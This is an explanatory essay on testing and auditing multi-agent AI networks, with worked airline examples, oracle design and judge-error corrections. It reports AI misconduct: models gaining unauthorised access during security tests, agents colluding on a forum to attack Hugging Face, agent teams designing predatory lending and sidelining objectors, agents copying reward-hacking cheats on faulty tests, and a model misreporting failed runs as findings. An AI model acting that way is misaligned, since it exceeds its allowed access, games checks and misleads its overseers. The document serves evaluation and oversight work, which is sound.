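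Two doctors then classified each suspected medical error without knowing which period it came from, and they agreed on only 70% of the cases. Their *kappa* was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion. If trained doctors disagree this often about medical records, reviewers of agent traces probably will too, so at least part of an audit needs two reviewers.

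A clean audit is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss failures. If reviewers notice a share s of failures and report none in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(s × n). With 300 cases, the limit is 1% if reviewers notice every failure and 2% if they notice half.

Audits of this size usually miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Human organisations have to accept this because nobody can read everything employees write, but a model can read far more than a person can.

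Anthropic had to search its transcripts after some of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents, but it had missed some transcripts that should have been included, and one of those contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

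The first scan missed the fourth incident because its list of transcripts was incomplete, so a larger sample from the same list would not have helped. An airline could make the same mistake if it audited conversations that ended normally and left out those that customers abandoned. The second scan was also limited because Claude reviewed only what the first pass had flagged. A tester can estimate what such a filter misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. t3n reports that manual checks of Anthropic's research system found errors that automated ones had missed.

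### Unannounced requests and drills

Shops sometimes hire *mystery shoppers*, who pose as ordinary customers and report on the service. In a network, a mystery shopper is a test request that arrives through the normal entry point while the system is serving real customers, and the tester already knows what should happen. For the airline, the request could come from a test passenger with a real booking on a flight the airline has set aside, so the seat tool makes a real change that staff can reverse.

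These requests are especially useful for finding unannounced changes. If the airline sends the same 100 requests every day, a harmful model update like the one in Bhardwaj's example should show up within a day. Tests run only before release would not detect it.

The agent has to believe the request is real, and this is becoming harder to achieve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mystery shopping has an advantage over model-written audits because only the customer is invented. Testers can also compare the results with an audit of real customers' requests. If seat changes pass 98% of the time for mystery shoppers and 88% for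 similar requests from real customers, the agents may be recognising the test, or the test requests may be too easy.

An emergency drill tests what happens after something has gone wrong. The fault injection in the previous section does this for the software, but a drill should also include the people. If the tester disables the seat tool for ten minutes, the trace will show whether the agents stop promising seats and refer customers to staff. The tester also needs to know whether a member of staff received those referrals, had enough information to act on them and could have shut the agents down.

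The same method can test Hodjat's rule that an agent should pass work to a person whenever its confidence falls below a set level. The tester prepares requests that the agent usually gets wrong and others that it usually gets right, then counts how many of each reach a person. An agent that refers everything would catch every error but save no work. The most dangerous errors are those the agent makes confidently, because a confidence threshold will never catch them.

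### Separation of duties and Anthropic's large teams

Many companies don't let the same employee request a payment and approve it. In the airline network, the seat-booking agent could propose a change, a second agent could approve it, and ordinary code could refuse any unapproved change. This arrangement needs two tests. In the first, a scripted reply makes the seat-booking agent call the tool without approval, and the code has to block the call every time. In the second, the tester submits wrong proposals and counts how many the approving agent rejects.

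Anthropic used a similar division of work in August 2026, when dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another checked the estimate and found that the proof depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Two independent external programs checked the finished proof.

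In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) described a much larger team at Anthropic in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using about a third as many output tokens. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. No researcher steered them. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work among the helpers, and the helpers to ask the lead when a task was unclear, but gave them no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

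*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how a team of 1,000 AI agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's theorem in 28.7 hours. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for tasks, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It first spread the statements among groups of 16 or 17 agents. After about half an hour, it postponed 47 difficult statements and assigned nearly everyone to ten others, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. Later, it sent about 750 helpers to the hardest part, which one agent had earlier given less than a 1% chance of completion. The helpers broke that part into 2,418 subtasks.

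Martin and colleagues describe several layers of checking and supervision:

- Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.
- A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- A separate monitor reviewed every action offline.
- A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the shared project.

The lead agent and its helpers resemble a company, but they can be supervised more closely, with every action checked before it takes effect. No employer could do this for 1,000 people, and few employees would accept it.

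The team's success is strong evidence that a very large group of agents can coordinate when a computer can check each finished piece. It is much weaker evidence about customer service, where no program can decide whether a reply was helpful. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* (2026) reports that over 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code for a working operating system. The checks in that case were weaker, because a system can start up correctly and still contain many faults.

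When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. A test with ten agents would probably not have revealed this problem, so at least some tests should use as many agents as the real system will.

### Where the comparison fails

**Agents that run on the same model can make the same errors.** Suppose the seat-booking agent gets 10% of its proposals wrong. If the approving agent catches 90% of those errors, only 1% of all proposals will be both wrong and approved. If the approving agent runs on the same model, misreads the same requests and catches only 40% of the errors, the figure rises to 6%. Human colleagues share some blind spots too, but usually not all of them.

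Agents may also copy one another's bad decisions. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating through an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum found a way to attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. According to the researchers, the agents knew the attack was unethical and beyond their remit, but believed they were helping the forum's research.

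The agents in the record of the Fermat proof all ran on Claude and still caught one another's mistakes, so agents that share a model don't always miss the same errors. An agent that sees only the finished statement may notice what its author overlooked. A developer can measure how much this helps by giving the approving agent real errors from past audits. Invented errors are less suitable because they may be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally. A second model from another company or a check in ordinary code should further reduce the number of errors that both agents miss.

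**Agents have no careers and no legal liability.** An employee who knows that audits happen may work more carefully for fear of losing their job. An agent without memory of earlier conversations has no record of past audits. Audits of agents therefore find faults but probably don't deter them, so a developer should rely more on blocking dangerous actions in code. Hodjat, arguing against a single all-purpose model, asks who is accountable when an AI's decision fails. Dividing the work among many agents doesn't answer that question, so the register of agents should name a person responsible for each one.

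**Human checks are slow.** Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each trace can read about 160 in an eight-hour day, which is 8% of the airline's 2,000 seat requests.

Teams of agents defer to experts less than companies expect their staff to. According to UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents tend to compromise between the expert and the others, even after being told which agent is the expert. Larger teams did worse. A developer who appoints a specialist should test whether the team's final answer matches the specialist's.

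In other respects, networks share some faults of human organisations. Anthropic and the MATS research programme compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 simulated business and software tasks. Infobae reports that the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in all 12. In one task, a bank wanted higher profits from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a strategy aimed at people in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

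The researchers partly blame the division of labour. Agents with narrow roles concentrated on their own tasks, and some ignored emails from agents that raised ethical concerns or dropped those agents from later conversations. Much the same can happen in a company, and Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business School calls the problems mainly managerial. The gap in ethics also depended on the model and was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two older models. A tester could run a drill in which one agent objects to a plan, then check whether the objection reaches the agent that makes the final decision.

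These methods are worth borrowing mainly because they can work better on agents than on people. An employee who recognises a mystery shopper will be on guard the next time, whereas a tester can reset an agent and send it the same request 100 times. A tester can also copy the whole network, change one job description and run both versions on the same requests, which an employer can't do with a human organisation. These tests work only if every run starts from the same stored data and uses the same model.

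## Whether parts that pass make a whole that passes

Suppose each agent in a network passes its own tests 95% of the time. A tester wants to know how often the whole network will pass, and whether it can fail in ways the separate tests could not have shown. Arithmetic can help estimate the network's pass rate, but new kinds of failure are harder to predict because they depend on how the agents react to one another.

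### Compounding, shared errors and checkers

If five agents work in series and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right in about 77% of runs (0.95⁵). With ten agents, the figure is about 60%.

Real agents probably don't fail independently, especially if they run on the same model. If all five fail on the same 5% of requests, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same request, their failures add up to 25% and the chain succeeds 75% of the time. Given only the separate pass rates, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, provided each agent does as well in the chain as it did alone and no error gets repaired.

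Shared errors make a chain of agents more reliable but a majority vote less reliable. If three agents are each wrong 5% of the time and vote on the same question, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time when their errors are fully shared. Letting the agents talk before they vote may not help. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that communication links agents' failures and that debate does not consistently beat a plain vote. Larger models may not help either. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent.

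*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for chains that doesn't assume the steps succeed independently. If each step succeeds with probability at least p whenever all earlier steps have succeeded, then all n steps succeed with probability at least pⁿ. At 95% per step, this lower bound stays above one half for up to 13 steps.

Adding a checking agent after each step changes the figures a lot. The examples below assume that errors are independent and that the checker either repairs an error or leaves it unchanged.

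| Checker after each of the five agents | One step succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 77% |
| Repairs 40% of errors | 97% | 86% |
| Repairs 80% of errors | 99% | 95% |
| Repairs 80% of errors but spoils 2% of correct work | 97% | 86% |

The better checker loses half its benefit if it spoils 2% of correct work, so a tester should give a checker correct work as well as faulty work.

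Li and colleagues also consider a task of 100 steps with a check every 13 steps, where each check repairs 99% of faulty states. The risk that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the risk is only 1.0%, because they assume that a check can repair 100 steps of accumulated error as reliably as 13. That seems unlikely for agents, which may have sent emails or changed bookings along the way.

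### Contracts between nodes

A standard way for engineers to reason from parts to a whole is to give each part a *contract*, which consists of an assumption (what the part needs from its surroundings) and a guarantee (what it delivers if those needs are met). In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a refund agent assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

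Testing part by part is sound if every node meets its contract and each node's guarantee satisfies what the next one assumes. In the airline network, for example, triage has to guarantee the flight number that the seat-booking agent assumes. If triage meets this guarantee in 97% of runs, and the seat-booking agent succeeds in 96% of the runs where its assumption holds, together they succeed in at least 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 93% of runs.

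The 96% still depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the seat-booking agent succeeds in 99% of short conversations and 80% of long ones. If nine in ten test conversations are short, its pass rate is 97%. If half the conversations that triage sends are long, the rate falls to about 90%, even though every conversation satisfies the assumption. A tester can reduce this risk by measuring each kind of input separately and using the worst figure.

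Stating the contract is the harder problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists three properties of LLM agents that break the usual assumptions: every agent's output varies, messages have no formal types, and meanings can drift as messages pass between agents. An invented example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third. During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but can't yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. The first agent would still have met a contract that required it to report whether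 the substation was stable.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying a network of any shape from its parts, and it describes using such contracts when outputs vary as an open challenge. Developers can still write contracts for anything ordinary code can check. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks only the sequence of tool calls, so it doesn't have to interpret messages. One of its basic rules is that a given event must eventually lead to a given response. For the airline, an error from the seat tool would have to lead to a referral to staff. At least one contract should also require the run to end, because agents can loop even when each follows its own rules, as happened in the video-making application.

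### The fourteen failure types of Cemri and colleagues

Actual failures give some idea of how much testing the parts separately would miss. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the most widely used list of such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. Human annotators agreed closely on the types (kappa = 0.88), and a language model then labelled the larger collection.

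System design problems make up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3% and weak checking of the result 23.5%. Older figures of 42%, 37% and 21% still appear, for example in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but they come from an earlier version with just over 200 traces.

The last column below is not part of the study. It gives the simplest test in which each type could appear.

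| Failure type | Share | Simplest test that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | |
| Ignores the task's requirements | 11.8% | One agent |
| Steps outside its role | 1.5% | One agent |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | One agent |
| Loses the conversation's history | 2.8% | One agent, long conversation |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | One agent |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | |
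| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | One agent, long conversation |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | One agent, vague message |
| Drifts off the task | 7.4% | One agent |
| Withholds information | 0.8% | Two agents, or a stub for the receiver |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Two agents, or a stub for the sender |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | One agent |
| **Checking the result** | | |
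| Ends the task too early | 6.2% | One agent |
| Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | One agent, prepared work to check |
| Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | One agent, prepared faulty work |

Only two types involve a second agent by definition, and together they account for less than 3% of the failures. But the types describe symptoms rather than causes, so this low share is not strong evidence for testing by parts. An agent can repeat a step when it runs alone, or because its neighbour keeps handing the request back. The table shows that a test of one agent *could* produce each symptom, but not how many of the 1,642 runs would have gone wrong without the other agents.

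The label "misalignment between agents" is also broader than it sounds. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked at 423 traces with that label and found that 258 came from mathematics set-ups that paired a solver with a proxy that only runs code. They then examined 242 traces from other set-ups and found 39 cases where one agent clearly misjudged what another knew, believed or intended to do.

A failure type that appears in a trace may not have caused the run to fail, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to an agent that investigates faults. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect checking appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type. A tester can look for it by giving one agent faulty work to check.

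The list is incomplete for agents that keep private data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the list's entries for lost history, restarts and repeated steps assume a shared process. The paper also adds failures missing from the list, such as one agent having a useful ability that the others never discover. Testing that agent alone would miss this failure, because the ability itself works.

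Cemri and colleagues also changed one of the frameworks, ChatDev, in which agents play roles in a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a new structure with stricter checking raised it by 15.6. Both changes kept the same underlying model, so testing the model alone would not have predicted either gain.

### The Gradient Institute's case

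Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. Their central claim is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider networks inside a single organisation that controls every agent, so their argument doesn't need hostile outsiders. They describe six ways for such a network to fail:

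- *Cascading reliability failures*: a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 on a chart, and the purchasing, production and transport agents all act on the number.
- *Communication failures*: two agents understand "stable" differently.
- *Monoculture collapse*: five fraud detectors share a base model and all miss the same new scheme.
- *Conformity bias*: one agent argues confidently for social-media advertising, and the rest of a planning team drops its other ideas.
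- *Deficient theory of mind*: one agent orders extra stock to meet a surge in demand while another raises prices by 250%, which ends the surge.
- *Mixed motives*: one agent wants full shelves and another wants little cash tied up in stock. The second requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

These examples are invented, and the report doesn't measure how often they happen. They also differ in how well they support the claim. A unit test with enough charts could catch the misread number, and a test with a stub could check whether the purchasing agent questions a tenfold jump. Separate tests could reveal the fraud detectors' shared blind spot if the tester compared the cases each one missed as well as the pass rates.

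The last two examples are much stronger. The stock agent and the pricing agent each make a sensible decision on the information they have, and the agents for shelves and cash each do well by their own measure. Each agent would pass a test on its own, but the company would still lose money. A test can find the problem only if it runs both agents together and uses an oracle that checks the company's profit. The dispute over order sizes also takes several rounds to develop, so a test that stops after one exchange would miss it.

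Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that the harm a failure could do increases gradually. Testers combine simulations with data from real use, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. At each stage they ask whether the test is *valid*, meaning that its result supports the conclusion they want to draw. For example, an agent that acts greedily in a simple game may not do so in a real negotiation over resources. Reid and colleagues also recommend retesting any agent after an update, since its neighbours may have adapted to the old version. They give no rule for how many agents each stage should include.

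### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that agents behave differently around other agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer the test expected.

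Vaid found that agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, then put agents in teams with a shared record of teammates' code from the previous round. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A tester who had measured only the lone agents would have badly mispredicted how agents behaved in the team.

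Many agents copied the cheat even after it had been rejected. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass. Warnings worked better if they came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After an honest agent warned the others in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

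Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. That gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because a problem that is easy to cheat on would make both agents and their neighbours more likely to cheat. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause, since they changed one feature at a time.

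The effect did not appear with every model or every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second network problem, so a developer who tested the whole network only on that problem would have found nothing wrong.

### Network shape

The way agents are connected also affects how much a faulty agent lowers performance. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in chains. Adding an inspector and instructing agents to challenge one another recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in the more fragile systems.

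These results come from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from only two systems of each shape. The comparison between shapes may also be uneven, because errors did the most damage in programming tasks, and one of the two chains and one of the two flat groups did only programming, while both hierarchies did all four kinds of task. Planted errors sometimes *improved* the result, by up to 12.1% in a system where agents debate before a judge, so a system can do better when its parts do worse.

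In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning game, teams whose members worked independently scored 70% lower than a single agent. In one task from the game, a single agent crafted a wall in three quick steps. A coordinated team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, neither of which was necessary, and only the third agent did useful work.

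Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The 17.2 figure describes errors within the traces. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if workers err independently and any surviving error spoils the result, n workers fail at most n times as often as one. The study's teams had no more than four agents, so under those conditions 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from about 53% for single agents to 63% for independent teams. Once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification no longer had a significant effect on performance.

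Studies also disagree about whether a central agent helps. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that an error spread fastest in networks with a hub and more slowly in decentralised ones, though it eventually reached nearly every agent in both. The flat layout also did best when Zhou, Zhang and colleagues withheld evidence from agents. The most likely explanation is that a hub helps when it checks what passes through it and does harm when it just relays an error to everyone. A tester can find out which kind a network has by sending its hub faulty work from a stub. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, changing the layout and changing the model fixed largely different runs, so a tester who has tried one still has reason to try the other.

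### The reply from those who test by parts

The entry-node procedure keeps adding agents until it tests the full network, so an interaction between two agents should appear as soon as a test includes both. People who test by parts therefore needn't claim that a network works whenever its parts do.

Vaid's results support this reply more than they first seem to. Many of the experiments used one live agent and a planted record, which served as a stub for a teammate. This setup produced the effect, and adding more cheats to the record changed fairly little. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one and 100% with three. For gpt-4.1, the corresponding rates were 9%, 86% and 94%. Team size alone had almost no effect. With an empty record, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of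 256.

However, the stub has to be realistic. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A tester who invented a teammate's message could easily have concluded that the problem was minor. The tester also has to know that the record matters. It is shared data, not a handoff, so a reachable subset built by following only handoffs could leave it out.

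Testing the whole network rarely shows where a fault lies, partly because failed runs often give no clear error signal, as *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports. Vaid's first teams cheated in 33% of cases even when the record was still empty, and watching more teams would not have explained why. The explanation came from smaller tests of one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, and after Vaid removed it, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

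Testing the parts separately therefore seems the better way to find and explain most failures, but only tests of the whole network can measure how often it fails in use. A developer needs both, and how to divide the budget between them is an open question.

### How large a subset is enough

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It introduces REPA, a model that measures how each agent responds to errors in its input and combines those responses along the network's connections to predict how far errors will spread. The paper's benchmark covers ten knowledge and reasoning settings. If the predictions also held for agents that use tools and share data, a tester could estimate much of the whole network's behaviour from its parts. But the predictions would not reveal a conflict between two agents that both work correctly.

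A more direct experiment would start from failures of whole networks and find out how few agents can reproduce them:

1. Collect 300 failed runs from varied networks of up to 12 agents, using real requests. Include some networks with shared memory and some with loops.
2. Restore the stored data from just before each failure, and rerun the whole network to confirm that the failure recurs.
3. Replace one live agent with a recording of its messages and run the test 20 times. If the failure still recurs about as often, leave the recording in place. Otherwise, put the agent back.
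4. Continue until no more agents can be replaced, and count those still live.

The result would be the shares of failures that need one, two, three, or more than three live agents. If none of the 300 failures needed more than three, the upper limit on the share of similar failures that do would be about 1%, by the 3/n rule. For a network of 12 agents, step 3 takes at most 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 replacements, or 1,560 runs. At the three cents a run that Bhardwaj paid, 300 failures would cost up to about $14,000.

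This would show which failures a small test can reproduce, but a tester who hasn't seen the failure might never think of the right test. The experiment therefore needs a second part, in which several teams of testers would get the same budget and the same networks, but no access to the recorded failures. One team could test only single agents, another up to pairs, another up to triples, and the last only the whole network. The best subset size would be the one whose team found the most of the 300 failures.

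Vaid's experiments suggest that one or two live agents with realistic recordings would reproduce a large share of failures. The most likely exceptions are failures that build up over many rounds, like the dispute over order sizes, and those that depend on several neighbours at once. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although nobody had shown them an example of cheating.

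## How to tell whether a test has passed

To count failures, a tester must be able to recognise them. A customer who asks "Is there wifi on the plane?" could get hundreds of correct answers, all worded differently, and at least as many wrong ones, so no tester can list them all in advance. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct the *oracle problem*. Free text makes this harder because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

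### Four kinds of oracle

| Oracle | Example from the airline | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check on the trace or stored data | After a request for seat 12A, the booking shows 12A and the seat tool ran once | Wrong seats; missing, repeated or forbidden calls | A false or confusing reply to the customer |
| Relation between runs | A reworded request leads to the same booking | Sensitivity to wording, even if nobody knows the right answer | Errors that occur in every version |
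| LLM judge | A model decides whether the reply answers the question | Irrelevant, incomplete or rude replies | Facts missing from what it reads, and mistakes it would make itself |
| Human review | An employee reads the trace | Problems that nobody thought to write a check for | Rare failures, because people can read only a small sample |

An exact check takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but the tester has to choose its condition carefully. If a customer asks for any window seat and the test accepts only 12A, an agent that books 12F will fail even though 12F is also a window seat.

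Exact checks can also compare an agent's answer with its tool's output. Dobslaw and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts bug reports. If its search function finds an earlier report of the same bug, the program must answer "duplicate" and repeat the ID that the function returned. A similar check for the airline would catch an invented baggage fee. It wouldn't catch the lookup tool's fault with wifi questions, because an agent that repeats the number of seats has reported the tool's output correctly.

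*Metamorphic testing* checks relations between runs. A customer who moves to 12A and then asks for the old seat back should end up with the original booking, and adding a bag should never lower the total fee. The tester can check the fee relation without knowing the right fee. But a relation can hold even when the answers are wrong. Suppose the tester checks that rewordings of a question get the same answer, and the question-answering agent passes each customer's sentence to its tool unchanged. "Is there wifi on the plane?" and "Does the plane have wifi?" both contain "plane", so both get the number of seats and the test passes. "Can I get wifi on board?" would expose the fault because it doesn't contain "plane".

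Two runs of the same request can disagree by chance. If a network books the right seat in 90% of runs and no two failures end in the same booking, two runs of an identical request will agree only 81% of the time. A tester who finds 80% agreement between reworded requests therefore has no reason to blame the wording. Dobslaw and colleagues measure agreement between identical requests separately from agreement between reworded ones, so that testers can distinguish the effect of wording from chance.

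An LLM judge would probably notice that a number of seats doesn't answer a question about wifi, but it can miss errors that aren't visible in the text. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A judge that read only the write-up could easily have accepted this finding.

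Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports a similar problem in a study of 936 research agents. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. The airline's judge should therefore see the trace and the final booking as well as the conversation.

People can miss things too, and they disagree, as the doctors in the hospital study did on 30% of cases. A written list of requirements helps, but the share of requirements met isn't a pass rate. The best models in Hong and colleagues' tests met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it. A polite, clear and prompt reply that changes the wrong seat might meet three requirements out of four. The tester should decide beforehand which requirements a run must meet to pass.

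### From one run to a verdict

Dobslaw and colleagues call a check on one run an *atomic oracle* and a rule that combines several checks an *aggregated oracle*. An earlier version of their paper gives two examples of these rules. If replies must follow a fixed data format, the test should fail if any run breaks the format. If replies should be polite, the test can pass when most of them are.

An LLM judge adds its own variation because it may give different verdicts on the same output. A tester can measure this variation by submitting one trace several times, though consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

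Strict pass criteria, such as requiring every run to pass, work badly with an unreliable judge. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good runs, a network that never fails will complete 20 runs without a rejection only 36% of the time. Dobslaw and colleagues recommend checking safety and compliance with fixed rules in ordinary code, and having humans review critical cases.

### Cognizant's neuro-san framework

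Cognizant's *Building Confidence in Agent Networks* (2026) describes a working design that combines a judge with repeated runs:

1. The tester writes an expectation in plain language, such as "the reply correctly summarises the document".
2. A second agent, the discriminator, reads the output and decides whether it meets the expectation.
3. The framework runs the test several times. The tester sets a "success ratio", the share of runs that must pass.
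4. A program called the Assessor records the failed outputs, and an agent sorts them into groups.

In Cognizant's example, a test passes in 7 of 10 runs. Two of the three failures contain claims that the source material doesn't support, and the third is incomplete or too general. The developer would probably start with the unsupported claims. The framework also allows multi-turn tests and checks on structured data, so a tester doesn't have to rely on the discriminator alone.

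This is the vendor's own account, and it doesn't include how often the discriminator is right. That matters a lot with so few runs. Suppose the tester requires 7 passes out of 10 runs. A network that succeeds only half the time will meet this requirement 17% of the time if the discriminator makes no mistakes, and 32% of the time if the discriminator accepts 95% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones.

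The Assessor also groups only the runs that the discriminator rejected. If the discriminator always accepts a certain kind of failure, that kind will never appear in a group, so the developer should also read some of the passed runs.

### How a judge's errors distort the pass rate

Suppose the same judge assesses 1,000 runs of a network whose true pass rate is 90%.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
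|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad runs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a pass rate of 87.5%, which is close to the true rate only because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. With the same judge, a network that succeeds half the time would score 57.5%, and a perfect one would score 95%. A 10-point rise in the true success rate would raise the reported pass rate by only 7.5 points.

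Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good runs that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of bad runs that it rejects, the expected reported rate is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

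For the airline, this is (0.875 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance. If q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

The tester can learn q₀ and q₁ only from a sample of runs that both people and the judge have labelled. The size of this sample limits how precise the corrected rate can be. With n judged runs, m₀ labelled bad runs and m₁ labelled good runs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

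±1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

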